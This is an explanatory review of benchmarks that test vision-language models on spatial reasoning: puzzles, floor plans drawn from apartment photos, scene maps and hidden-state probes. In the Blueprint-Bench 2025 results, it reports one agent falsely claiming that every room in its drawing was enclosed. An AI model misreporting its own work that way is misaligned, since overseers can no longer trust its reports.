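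The SpatiaLite paper attributes this to a vision-driven strategy. That's possible, but the text version also requires the model to reconstruct the arrangement of the blocks from symbols, which alone could take extra tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have turned the picture into a written board before planning, so its success doesn't show that it simulated the moves visually.

### Do the models imagine in language?

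Lian and colleagues classify mental rotation as a visual task, cube rolling and the Rubik's cube as linguistic tasks, and the two planning puzzles as a mixture. Under this classification, the models' near-perfect results on cube rolling and poor results on mental rotation look like evidence that the models can imagine only in words.

However, the two kinds of task also had different prompts. For every puzzle except mental rotation, the main results come from prompts with both an image and a detailed description. For mental rotation, the models had only images, because the coordinates of the cubes would have nearly revealed the answer. On Huarong Dao, changing only the form of the prompt changed o4-mini's score by more than 50 points.

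The task leaves out the coordinates on the grounds that a list of them would almost give the answer away. If that is right, working out the new view is easy, and the hard part is recovering the structure from the pictures. The task would then mostly measure structured representation, despite its name. Giving the models the coordinates and seeing whether they still fail would test this.

The other tasks don't match the capacities one to one either. Cube rolling tests how well a model predicts transformations from a state that the prompt largely supplies. Sokoban requires planning, but a player can also lose the level by mispredicting a single push. Lian and colleagues therefore examined the models' written reasoning. They attributed most failures in mental rotation to perception, those on the Rubik's cube to transformation, and those on the planning puzzles to strategy.

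In its written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro converted the cube structures into coordinates and calculated with them, which worked only for very simple structures. This is reasonable evidence that it used language for this task. But written reasoning consists of words whatever happens in the hidden states, so it can't show that a model has no other way of simulating a scene. It also can't show where an error began, because a model that misread the board in its first layers may then write what looks like a bad strategy.

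### Training a model to predict the next state

Lian and colleagues also tried to build a spatial world model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, in two stages. For the first, they made random moves in the puzzles to produce 20,000 prediction exercises, such as giving the faces of a Rubik's cube after two turns or the layout of a Sokoban board after some pushes. DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reasoning for each exercise. The second stage used 5,000 correct solutions, some from stronger models and some reconstructed from the known answers.

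After both stages, accuracy on cube rolling rose from 12.5% to 42.3%, and on the Rubik's cube from 20.1% to 44.7%. The second stage alone raised them to 26.4% and 32.4%. Accuracy on mental rotation rose from 4.3% to 7.5%. The model solved no Sokoban or Huarong Dao puzzles before or after training, although its predictions of the board layout improved.

The researchers froze the image encoder and the projector, so the language model received the same visual tokens as before, and any improvement came from changes to the language model itself. This fits the results: the largest gains were on puzzles with a written description, and the model barely improved at mental rotation, where it depended on the pictures. The unchanged visual input doesn't explain the zeros on the planning puzzles if those prompts also contained the layout in text, as they did in the main test. The two-stage training also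 used five times as many examples as the second stage alone, so some of its advantage may come from the additional examples rather than from practice at prediction.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, did nearly the opposite. They froze the language model of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and trained only the image encoder and projector, using 20,000 questions about what is on a Sokoban board and where. The model's accuracy at giving the row and column of a marked square rose from 23.3% to 90.8%. Its accuracy at predicting the outcome of a single move rose from 50.0% to 89.3%, even though the language model, which does the predicting, had not changed. It also solved 20.4% of levels instead of 5.8% when it saw the updated board every few moves.

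The same training gave a sister model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a perfect score at locating squares, but its score on single moves stayed at 20.7%, about chance. Only training on the rules improved its single-move score. The Thinking model had been failing mainly at representation and the Instruct model at prediction, a difference not visible in their Sokoban scores from a picture, 1.3% and 0.9%. Zhang and colleagues also trained the Thinking model on 8,000 levels with complete solutions, but its success rate from text fell from 32.4% to 18.7%.

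### Hidden cubes and newer models

*StateSight* (Lin, August 2026) tested structured representation more directly. In one of its three tasks, the model sees a tower of cubes drawn at an angle and has to count all the cubes, including hidden ones that support those above. GPT-5.5 was right for 33.3% of 300 towers and Claude Sonnet 5 for 18.7%, while thirty adults averaged 68.8% on 20 towers. The models did better when shown an unfolded cube and asked which face would be opposite a given one after folding. GPT-5.5 scored 59.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53.3%, compared with 80.8% for people.

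Lin switched off the two models' reasoning, limited their answers to 128 and 64 tokens, and gave GPT-5.5 images at low detail, so these scores don't show what the models can do at their best. They are more useful as a measure of what the models can work out without writing anything down. The people had unlimited time and could zoom in, but could not draw. The towers may also be partly ambiguous, because a tall column can completely hide a short one behind it, and Lin describes no step for removing such cases. But the rules of the block-counting task in Game2Real-Bench exclude any cube that is invisible and supports nothing.

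Accuracy hardly changed when Lin asked for a written derivation on 30 towers. Across all three tasks, 72 of 180 derivations contained a misreading of the picture and 41 used a wrong procedure, according to an automatic classification that Lin treats with caution.

Full reasoning can make a much larger difference. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on all 1,400 questions in Game2Real-Bench from 28.3% to 69.8%. On the group of games that includes rolling cubes and counting hidden blocks, the model also reached 69.8%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 59.0%. Liu and colleagues found smaller gains of 6 to 11 points for three open models, and suggest that extra reasoning can't always correct an early misreading of the image.

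Models can still fail spatial puzzles when they reason at length. *PolyComp* (Patel, 2026) tested whether models could identify which of four pairs of cube assemblies would fit together to form a given solid. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 39.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 27.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol used almost 43,000 tokens per problem, which cost about 95 cents. Patel chose 100 of the 120 problems because GPT-5.5 got them wrong, and collected no human scores, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would do on ordinary puzzles of this kind.

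Two experiments help explain why rotation remains hard. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Hayashi and Hirata (2026) asked GPT-5.2 which of three cube stacks was not a rotated copy of a fourth. It scored 50%, compared with about 79% for people. They then gave it a tool that rotated the objects on command and returned pictures, so it no longer had to imagine the rotation, but it still scored only 50% to 62.5%. When the tool could also reset the objects to a standard orientation, accuracy rose to as much as 97.5%.

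GPT-5.2 could evidently compare two stacks in the same position, and the tool could rotate them, but the model couldn't tell how two views were related. In a separate check with turns of 15 degrees, it named the right direction in one case out of six. This suggests that a model may fail at mental rotation because it can't work out the orientation from a picture, a step that comes before imagining the rotation in words or images.

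Monjoree and Yan (2026), in *Agentic AI with Structured CoT for Enhancing AI's Spatial Intelligence*, made the orientation easier to extract. They used a standard 30-question test in which the test-taker sees one object rotated and applies the same rotation to another. GPT-5.6 scored 13.3%, below the 20% expected from guessing. A detailed verbal procedure raised this to 40–48%, and adding labelled axes to the pictures raised it to 96–100%. Undergraduates had averaged 63.6% without axes. Since the procedure includes checking the axes of each answer option, the model may have ignored the object's shape and chosen by turning the three labelled axes, which is much like rolling a cube in words.

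Later benchmarks for the Rubik's cube have moved from predicting turns to solving the puzzle. In *CubeBench* (2025), leading models failed every task that required a long sequence of moves. In *SpatialWorld* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, with 50%, but the two set-ups differ too much to measure progress by comparing these results.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 225 Sokoban levels with one to three boxes. When the models had to give the whole plan at once, GPT-6.1 solved 61.8% of levels from images and 66.2% from text, while Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.2% and 80.0%. Reading the board from an image instead of text therefore lowered their success rates little or not at all. The length of the plan mattered much more. From images, GPT-6.1 solved 78.7% of levels with one box but only 45.3% of levels with three. Even when the two models saw the updated board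 after at most three moves, they failed 140 attempts in total, and 131 of those ended with a push that made the level unsolvable.

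## Drawing floor plans from apartment photographs in Blueprint-Bench 2

*Blueprint-Bench 2*, which the company Andon Labs released in May 2026, tests whether AI agents can work out an apartment's floor plan from photographs. An agent here is a model that works in steps and can use tools, for example to open files or run code. The mental rotation task in SpatiaLite gave models eight views of one small structure. An apartment is harder to piece together, because most photographs show a single room and none shows the whole layout.

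Each agent goes through 50 apartments in turn. For each one, it looks at about 20 interior photographs and draws a plan showing the rooms, their relative sizes and the doors between them. It keeps a notepad across apartments, where it can write down strategies and common patterns.

Suppose one photograph shows a sofa beside an open door, with tiled floor beyond it. Another shows a tiled kitchen and, through the doorway, the arm of a sofa. The agent has to recognise that both photographs show the same doorway from opposite sides and conclude that the kitchen opens onto the living room. It then has to do this for every other door, judge the rooms' sizes from pictures taken at different distances, and fit all the rooms into one floor plan.

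Blueprint-Bench 2 mainly tests structured representation. A floor plan is a kind of cognitive map because it doesn't depend on where the photographer stood, and other researchers have asked models to build similar maps from video or a few views. The agent doesn't have to predict the result of a movement or plan a route, although matching two views of a door may draw on some of the same abilities.

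### Turning a drawing into a score

*Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025) sets out the drawing rules for the first version of the test. Walls are black lines, doors are green lines, and every room has a red dot in the middle. The plan leaves out windows and furniture. A program measures each room's area by filling outwards from the red dot until it reaches black or green pixels. It then checks the walls for green pixels to find which rooms share a door.

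The program numbers the rooms by size, with 1 for the largest, without identifying which one is the kitchen. It then compares the numbered plan with a correct one adapted from the apartment's listing.

Petersson and colleagues first tried using language models to read the plans, so that rooms could be labelled by type. The models often listed neighbouring rooms as connected when there was no door between them, and tended to name the living room as the largest even when it wasn't. Fixed rules avoid these errors but penalise careless drawing, since a gap in a wall can make two rooms merge. According to Epoch AI's independent summary, *Blueprint-Bench 2*, the second version of the benchmark also uses a deterministic score, with no language model as judge.

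The score has six parts, with the same weights in both versions:

| Part | Weight | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 50% | which pairs of rooms share a door |
| Degree similarity | 20% | how many doors each room has |
| Density similarity | 10% | the share of all possible pairs of rooms that connect |
| Room count | 10% | the number of rooms |
| Door count | 5% | the number of doors |
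| Orientation | 5% | how many doors run each way on the plan |

An agent that draws the right number of rooms and doors will normally get full marks for density, room count and door count. That is a quarter of the total, even if every door is in the wrong place. Andon Labs therefore has to rescale the raw scores to make them meaningful, and does so by setting a random baseline to 0 and a perfect plan to 1:

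score = (raw score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the baseline were 0.40, for example, a raw score of 0.75 would become 0.58. A published score of 0.58 therefore doesn't mean that 58% of the connections were right. Plans that score at or below the baseline get 0.

### A four-room example

Jaccard similarity is the number of connections that appear in both plans, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

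J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A is the set of connections in the correct plan and B is the set in the agent's plan. For example, an apartment might have a living room of 24 square metres, a bedroom of 14, a kitchen of 10 and a bathroom of 5. Under the first version's rule, these are rooms 1, 2, 3 and 4. The living room has doors to the bedroom and the kitchen, and the bathroom opens only off the bedroom, so the correct connections are 1–2, 1–3 and 2–4.

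One agent gets the sizes right but puts the bathroom door in the living room. Its connections are 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4. Two of these match the correct plan, and the two plans together contain four different connections, so J is 2/4, or 0.5.

A second agent puts every door in the right place but draws the kitchen slightly larger than the bedroom. The kitchen therefore becomes room 2 and the bedroom room 3, so the program reads the same doors as 1–3, 1–2 and 3–4. Two connections out of four match, so J is again 0.5.

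The second agent may even end up with the lower total. In the correct plan, rooms 1 to 4 have 2, 2, 1 and 1 doors. The first agent's plan gives 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the second agent's gives 2, 1, 2 and 1. If the degree part is an ordinary correlation between each agent's list and the correct one, the first agent gets about 0.58 for it and the second gets 0, so a small error about size would lower this part of the score more than a door in the wrong room.

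Random guessing also scores higher with four rooms than it would in most homes. An agent that picked three of the six possible connections at random would have an average J of about 0.37. With eight rooms and seven connections, the average falls to 0.15.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most models in the first Blueprint-Bench did no better than the random baseline. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 beat it by a statistically significant margin, but every model scored well below humans on the 12 apartments for which Petersson and colleagues had plans drawn by people. Some of the worst results came from models that did not follow the drawing rules, such as the image generator Nano Banana, which kept adding furniture.

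Letting models work as agents didn't help much in 2025. One agent, using GPT-5, looked at all the photographs, wrote a program to draw the plan and submitted the result without looking at it. Another, using Claude 4 Opus, checked its drawings and corrected some mistakes, but finally stated, falsely, that every room was fully enclosed.

The second version tests only agents. In late May 2026, Doroshenko's newsletter listed GPT-5.5 as the leader among 12 models, with 0.362. By 28 October, the leaderboard had 34 models and nine of them had overtaken GPT-5.5. These are some of the scores on that date:

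| | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 |
| Human baseline (12 apartments) | 0.586 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.544 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.512 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.419 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.362 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.330 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.265 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.245 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 |

Five models scored at or below the random baseline, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google DeepMind designed for robots. Newer models didn't always score higher. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.145, less than Opus 4.7. The small Claude Haiku 5.5 outscored both Opus models, although its predecessor had not beaten the baseline.

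Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the leading models' scores by release date and found that they rose by about 0.04 a month, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would mean that every point lay on the line). At that rate, the best model would reach a perfect score about ten months after matching people. The trend probably can't continue that far, because the photographs may not show which of two similarly sized rooms is larger, and even an excellent model would lose points if it guessed wrong.

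Better drawing may account for some of the improvement, but probably not most of it. Andon Labs found that all the models it tested scored about 90% on room count, so even the weak ones usually drew roughly the right number of rooms. They lost the most points on identifying which rooms connect.

### The tie with the human baseline

Gemini 4 Carbon's result is the best evidence so far that a frontier model can match people at reconstructing a layout from ordinary photographs. But the human score is much less certain than the model's because it comes from 12 apartments instead of 50.

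If scores vary between apartments with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 12 apartments has a standard error of 0.2/√12, or about 0.06, and a 95% interval for the human score would run from about 0.47 to 0.70. That interval includes the scores of Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but it is also wide enough that people could be clearly better than any model. The 12 apartments may also be easier or harder than the other 38, and comparing people and models on the same 12 would settle this.

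Equal scores can also come from different mistakes. In the first version, every human plan connected the rooms correctly, and the errors were in ranking the rooms by size. Petersson and colleagues thought their scoring penalised these errors harshly and that another method would show a much larger human lead. If the human plans in the second version are the same or similar, people are like the second agent in the four-room example.

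That would explain how someone could get every door right and still score only 0.586. Gemini 4 Carbon may have reached the same score by judging room sizes better but misplacing more doors. If so, the human plans would be more useful for finding a way through an apartment. Publishing the Jaccard part separately, with rooms matched by type instead of size, would show whether it did.

### Plans without left or right

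Blueprint-Bench 2 compares plans under the eight symmetries of a square (four rotations, each with or without a mirror flip). Ignoring rotation is reasonable because photographs rarely show which way is north, but ignoring reflection is harder to justify. If a photograph taken from the living room shows the kitchen door to the left of the bedroom door, a mirrored plan contradicts the photograph but still gets full marks.

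The problem is not limited to the final matching step. A list of which rooms connect doesn't record left or right, so a mirrored plan would also have passed under the first version's rules. An agent could even swap a bedroom and a bathroom on opposite sides of a corridor, changing nothing else, and lose no points for the connections. Someone who used this plan to get from the kitchen to the bathroom would pass through the right rooms but turn the wrong way at the end.

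The scores also barely measure distance and shape. The program uses the areas only to rank the rooms by size, so it treats rooms of 24, 14, 10 and 5 square metres the same as rooms of 15, 14, 13 and 12. A square bedroom and a long narrow one can get the same score. Petersson and colleagues tried to account for shape by measuring how far points along the walls of one plan were from the walls of the other, but small mistakes lowered the score sharply and unpredictably. They suggest adding shapes and room types if models start to score perfectly.

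A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can work out which rooms connect and roughly how they rank in size, but weak evidence that it has the structured representation needed to tell whether a wardrobe will fit in a corner. An agent could store the connections as a written list, much as a model can simulate rolling a cube by rewriting the names of its colours, and then use a program to arrange rectangles that satisfy the list. It could produce a floor plan this way even if the model's own representation of the apartment contained little geometry.

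### Guessing from typical apartments

Homes tend to have small bathrooms, and a bathroom seen next to a bedroom often opens onto that bedroom. An agent that knows such patterns can infer doors it never saw. The notepad may help, since Andon Labs reports that the best models use their notes to build knowledge of typical layouts.

The baseline already accounts for some of this. For the first version, Petersson and colleagues produced the "random" plans by having language models and image generators draw typical apartments without seeing any photographs, which makes the baseline similar to a test with a blank image. If the second version uses the same kind of baseline, a score above 0 means that an agent did better than those earlier models did using only general knowledge of apartments.

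Knowledge of typical layouts is unlikely to explain 0.586 on its own, because the model would have to guess the plan of an unseen apartment about as accurately as someone looking at the photographs could draw it. It could explain part of the result, since Gemini 4 Carbon probably knows more about apartments than the models that drew the baseline plans. Gemini 4 Carbon also has notes from the earlier apartments. If it never sees the correct plans, those notes can contain only its own conclusions, but they could still help it draw more consistently.

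A more direct test would be to give the same agent its notepad and photographs of a different apartment, then score its drawing against the original apartment's floor plan. The difference from its normal score would show how much the right photographs helped. Comparing its scores on early and late apartments, with and without the notepad, would show how much the notes helped. Unusual homes, such as one where the largest room is a bedroom or the only way to the kitchen is through a bathroom, would be especially informative.

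## Building and revising a map from partial views

A floor plan records how rooms connect, but not where the sofa is or which way it faces. In three benchmarks, VLMs see only part of a scene at a time and must then produce a finer map, with a position for every object. Comparing this map with the real layout shows where the model went wrong if the map reflects what the model knows, but reveals much less if the model makes the map up on request.

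### Rooms on a ten-by-ten grid

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about 288 indoor videos. The questions cover topics such as the distance between two objects, the size of a room and the route from one place to another. On a sample of 400 questions, people scored 79%, 33 points higher than the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

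The researchers also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to place the centre of each object on a 10-by-10 grid. They compared the distance between each pair of objects on its grid with the distance on the correct map and accepted errors of up to one square. The model got 64% of adjacent pairs right, but its accuracy fell steeply for objects further apart. Yang and colleagues concluded that it forms a series of local world models instead of a single global one.

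That is plausible, since neighbouring objects often appear in the same frame and distant ones rarely do. But a single global map with the wrong scale would produce the same pattern. If every distance on the map is 20% too long, a distance of one square is off by 0.2 and passes the test, while a distance of eight squares is off by 1.6 and fails. Rescaling the maps before scoring them would show how much of the decline comes from wrong scale.

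When asked which of several objects was nearest to another, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 56% of the time if it wrote a map first and 46% if it didn't. It scored 66% when given the correct map, and 78% when that map used a finer 20-by-20 grid. All these scores are multiples of 2%, which is consistent with a test of only the 50 questions of this type in the sample. If so, writing a map first gave the model five more correct answers.

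Small specialised models now come close to the human score on VSI-Bench. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) reports 73.0 for a model with 4 billion parameters, and *SpatialMind* (2026) reports 72.3 for one with 10 billion. *Space-X* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model, scores only 53.1 on its own and 66.4 as part of an agent that collects evidence from selected parts of the video.

Much of the specialists' lead comes from flaws in the benchmark. In VSI-Bench, the answer to 53% of the counting questions is 2. *ReVSI* (2026) corrects the annotations, balances the answers and limits the questions to what the sampled frames show. On this version, the fine-tuned Cambrian-S-7B fell from 67.5 to 49.1, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at about 61. *ReVSI* also asked models to count a type of object after removing every frame that showed it. GPT-5.2 correctly answered zero 74% of the time and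 Cambrian-S-7B 1.1% of the time, so the fine-tuned model had mostly learned what rooms tend to contain. A newer specialist, the 9-billion-parameter model in *Annotations as Rollouts* (2026), scored 58.2 on the corrected version, 14.9 points lower than on the original.

### Questions that no single photograph answers

*MindCube* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the video with a few photographs and tests models on things outside the current view. It has 21,154 questions on 3,268 images. Most sets of photographs show a central object from four sides. In the others, the camera either turns on the spot or moves around objects that hide one another.

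One item shows a white jar from the front, left, back and right. The model must say what is to the left of the jar from the fourth viewpoint, where only a white headboard is visible behind it. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that the researchers had trained to reason in words listed what stands behind the jar in each picture, in order: a table with cups, a patterned bed sheet, a clothes rack and the white headboard.

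Suppose the front camera looks north. The table is then north of the jar. The left camera looks east at the bed sheet, the back camera looks south at the clothes rack, and the right camera looks west at the headboard. Someone looking west has south on their left, so the correct answer is the clothes rack, which was also the model's answer.

This requires combining the pictures but very little geometry. In any such set, the object to the left of the jar is the one behind it in the previous picture, and the object to the right is the one behind it in the next picture. A model that learned this rule could answer from a list of four names, without representing how far away anything is.

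The best of the 17 models, DeepSeek-VL2-Small, scored 47.6%, compared with 32.4% for random guessing. Five people averaged 94.6% on a subset of 1,050 questions. GPT-5 scored 93.3% when the camera turned on the spot, so Wang and colleagues' description of the models as barely better than chance doesn't hold for every kind of question. When the camera photographed a central object from four sides, GPT-5 scored only 34.2%. Its overall score is also listed as 47.6%, but its scores on the three kinds of question would average about 38% on the full benchmark. The listed figure probably comes from the subset, which has a larger share of the questions GPT-5 does well on.

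### Writing a map before answering

Wang and colleagues then tested whether maps help, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B and the 1,050-question subset. A written map counts as correct here if it gets the relations between all the objects right.

| | Right answers | Correct maps |
|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | | |
| Photographs, direct answer | 37.8% | – |
| Photographs, reasoning in words | 40.5% | – |
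| Photographs, own map, then reasoning | 41.3% | 7.4% |
| Correct map instead of photographs, direct answer | 32.0% | – |
| Correct map instead of photographs, reasoning | 41.4% | – |
| **After fine-tuning** | | |
| Direct answer | 52.7% | – |
| Reasoning in words | 55.4% | – |
| Own map, then direct answer | 54.3% | 45.5% |
| Own map, then reasoning | 57.8% | 35.3% |
| **After reinforcement learning as well** | | |
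| Reasoning in words | 59.1% | – |
| Own map, then reasoning | 61.3% | 35.3% |

With 1,050 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. Before training, the model evidently couldn't make much use of a map, since it reasoned about equally well with a correct map, its own map (which was nearly always wrong) or no map.

Most of the later improvement came from training on the answers, which added 15 points without any maps. Writing a map as well as reasoning in words added about 2 points over reasoning alone. That is within the margin of error, although the version with a map also scored slightly higher when the researchers removed the words "front", "left", "back" and "right" from the prompts. The version that wrote a map and answered immediately produced more correct maps than the version that also reasoned, but it answered fewer questions correctly.

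In another run, the training maps always listed the objects in the same spatial order, and accuracy reached 70.7%. The researchers don't use this as their main result because a fixed order lets the model fill in the map by following a pattern.

Trained models have since scored much higher, with 82.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model in *ACE-Brain-0* (2026). A map built by an external tool can also help a stronger model, as in *World2Mind* (2026), where one raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 75.1% to 81.6%. However, *Spatial-TTT* (2026) reports only 63.9% for Gemini 3 Pro without help, so scores from different papers are hard to compare.

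### Letting the model choose where to look

*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose its own views, instead of giving it preselected ones as the two benchmarks above do. The model starts at a random place in three connected rooms, each a six-by-six grid with four objects. It knows the number of rooms and the names of the objects. It can turn, walk to an object in view, or look at the 90 degrees in front of it, and it stops when it decides it has seen enough or after 20 steps. It then answers questions, such as what it would see after a given series of moves, or in what order the objects would appear during a full turn.

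The researchers call what the agent builds a spatial belief. Ideally, it matches the probability of each possible layout given what the agent has seen and done:

B(S) ≈ P(S | h)

Here S is a layout and h is the history of observations and actions so far.

Every scene comes in an image version and a text version. The text version gives directions and distances in broad categories, so the agent doesn't have to interpret pictures but still has to combine views. For example, an agent at (0, 0) facing north reads that a chair is "front-left" and at "mid" distance. The chair is therefore 22.5 to 45 degrees to the left and between two and four squares away, so it could be at (−1, 2), (−2, 2) or (−2, 3). The agent walks to a lamp at (−2, 0), faces north again and reads that the chair is straight ahead, still at mid distance. Only (−2, 3) fits both descriptions, because (−2, 2) is exactly two squares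 from the lamp, which is too close to count as mid.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the models observations collected by a scripted agent, to separate exploration from reasoning. The table shows average accuracy (%) over nine tasks.

| | Images, own exploration | Images, scripted | Text, own exploration | Text, scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0 | 57.1 | 72.0 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.5 | 81.5 | 86.5 |
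| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.6 | 43.1 | 65.9 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.3 | 24.9 | 36.8 | 45.6 |
| Humans | 96.4 | – | 86.7 | – |

The three human volunteers did better with images than with text, while every model did better with text. The volunteers explored only five scenes of each kind, but their lead over the models with images is far too large for the small sample to explain.

GPT-5.2 lost 11 points in the image version when it had to explore for itself. It tended to go straight through any new door, leaving the room it was in half explored. Gemini 3 Pro usually looked all the way round first, and lost only 3 points. The scripted agent also looks all the way round first and needs about 9 steps, compared with 13.6 for Gemini 3 Pro and 17.2 for GPT-5.2. With four rooms, the losses grew to 12 points for GPT-5.2 and 5 for Gemini 3 Pro.

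Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that interpreting images is a bigger bottleneck than active exploration, although they call exploration a primary one. In the table, the scripted agent for text is more thorough than the one for images. When the researchers used the simpler script for both, GPT-5.2 scored 83.9% from text and Gemini 3 Pro 86.7%, about 26 points more than each scored from images. The two models scored 3 to 12 points lower when they chose their own views than when a script chose them.

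According to *Seeking in Space* (2026), studies of active exploration seldom report both a chance score and a score with ideal observations. Zhang and colleagues report something close to an ideal-observation score but no chance scores, which makes some low results hard to interpret. For example, both leading models scored 36.7% at describing where one object would be from another object's position, a task that gives half marks for a correct distance alone.

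### A map after every step

During exploration, the researchers repeatedly asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro for a map with the coordinates and facing direction of every object seen so far. They scored the positions with this formula:

(K/N) × exp(−RMSE/L)

K is the number of objects on the model's map, and N is the number on the correct map. RMSE is the typical error in position, and L is the typical distance of the objects from the origin. If L is six squares, a complete map with a typical error of two squares scores 0.72. A map with the same error that leaves out three of twelve objects scores 0.54.

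In the text version, both models' final maps scored about 80% overall, counting position, direction and facing equally. In the image version, GPT-5.2 scored 32% and Gemini 3 Pro 52%. Facing scored lowest, with GPT-5.2 correct for 20% of objects and Gemini 3 Pro for 32%. Guessing among the four possible directions would give 25%.

The researchers also found that the maps got worse over time. GPT-5.2 scored 72% for the positions of objects it had just seen, but only 42% for positions on its final map. They attribute this to the model overwriting correct information. That probably happens, but the final score also falls if the agent never found some of the objects, and GPT-5.2 often stopped too early. Gemini 3 Pro explored more thoroughly, and its score fell only from 69% to 63%.

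A separate stability score measures how often an object's position on the map is at least as accurate as it was one step earlier. In the image version, GPT-5.2 scored 56% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 62%. A model that remembered the layout but redrew the map each time with small random errors would score about 50%, so these figures are weak evidence of forgetting.

### When the furniture moves

To test revision, Zhang and colleagues moved or turned four objects after the agent had finished exploring. The agent kept its record of the original scene, explored again and reported what had changed. With text, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro found nearly all the changes. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 68% at identifying moved objects and 14% at identifying turned ones, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 83% and 24%. GPT-5.2 also kept exploring for an average of 6.2 steps after it had seen the last changed object.

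The researchers use the term "belief inertia" for a pull towards the old layout. For an object that has moved, they calculate

cos θ × exp(−d²/2σ²)

where θ is the angle between the remaining error and the direction of the old position, d is how far the object has moved on the model's map, and σ is the model's usual error for objects that stayed put. Suppose a chair moves from (2, 3) to (6, 3), but the model's map only shifts it from (2, 3) to (3, 3). The remaining error points straight back to the old position, so the cosine is 1. If σ is one square, the inertia is 0.61. A model with no bias towards the old position should average about zero.

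In the image version, average inertia for position was 0.35 for GPT-5.2 and 0.14 for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 0.13 and 0.06 in the text version. For objects that had turned, GPT-5.2's map kept the old orientation 69% of the time with images and 6% with text, while Gemini 3 Pro's kept it 51% of the time with images and 8% with text.

The result for position is better evidence of a failure to revise than the result for orientation, because the models could locate new objects fairly well but could barely tell which way objects faced, even on first seeing them. A model that can't see that a chair has turned gets no evidence that its map is wrong, and one that misreads a chair as facing north may do so both times without relying on memory. Showing the changed room to a new agent with no memory of the old one would help separate a failure to revise from a failure of perception. If the new agent's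 answers matched the old map just as often, the problem would be in perception.

### Does a written map reveal an internal one?

A model that writes a map might be copying out a layout it already represents, assembling one for the first time from separate facts, or inventing something plausible. Evidence from text-only language models supports the second possibility. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) found that these models mostly store relationships as pairwise links and combine them when a question requires it, rather than placing everything in one coordinate system in advance.

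Invention is the easiest of the three to rule out. Yang and colleagues compared the maps with the real rooms, but knowing that bedside tables stand next to beds would help a model place neighbouring objects even without the video. Zhang and colleagues generated their rooms by computer, so knowing how furniture is usually arranged helps much less. The accurate maps in the text version must therefore come mainly from what the agent observed.

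Showing that a model uses its map is harder, even when the model has just written it. For the white jar, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained to write a map before reasoning placed the clothes rack behind the jar from the first viewpoint on its map, and the table behind it from the second. It then swapped the two in its reasoning. The map and the reasoning both put the bed sheet on the left from the fourth viewpoint, but the model chose the table.

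Zhang and colleagues tried to address this doubt. When they supplied the correct map, both models scored about 95% in both versions, so the format contains enough information for the tasks. When they asked the models to write their own map before answering, accuracy fell slightly. They infer that the written map loses some of the model's internal belief. But accuracy would also fall if the models had no internal map and normally answered straight from the history of observations, since writing a map would then only add mistakes.

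Their remaining evidence is that when a model made a better map of a scene, it also tended to answer more questions about the scene correctly. The correlation was 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.65 for Gemini 3 Pro in the image version, and 0.42 and 0.47 in the text version. This makes the maps useful for diagnosing errors, which is all the researchers claim. The correlation doesn't show that the map produces the answers, because exploring a scene badly would make both the map and the answers worse.

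*AnswerMap* (2026) uses a more direct test for a simpler kind of map, which marks the parts of a single image that matter for a question. Deleting the marked parts changed 53% of a model's correct answers on one set of questions, compared with 8% for random parts of the same size. An equivalent test for a room would be to move one object on the model's written map and see whether only the answers about that object change. If only those answers changed, this would show that the model uses the map it wrote. To find out whether it relies on an unwritten map, researchers need to edit its hidden states and check how its answers change.

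## Finding a map of the scene in a model's hidden states

A model could encode a map of a room without being able to describe it. Wang and Gao (2026), in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, looked for such a map in the hidden states of two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They found a faint encoding of the objects' layout in the middle layers, but only weak evidence that the models use it to answer questions. Other researchers have shown more convincingly that encoded positions affect answers, though mostly for positions in the 2D image.

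### Separating an object's position from its identity

Wang and Gao generated 1,000 scenes in which coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders stand at random places on a flat floor. A camera follows a random path through each scene and records 16 frames. An object's colour and shape are independent of its position, so they can't be used to predict where it stands.

To get one vector per object at a given layer, the researchers average the hidden states of the image patches that the object covers, giving more weight to patches it covers more fully. They then average over the frames. The program that drew the scene supplies the object's exact outline, so the model doesn't have to find it.

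The method assumes that this vector is a sum:

h = identity + position + noise

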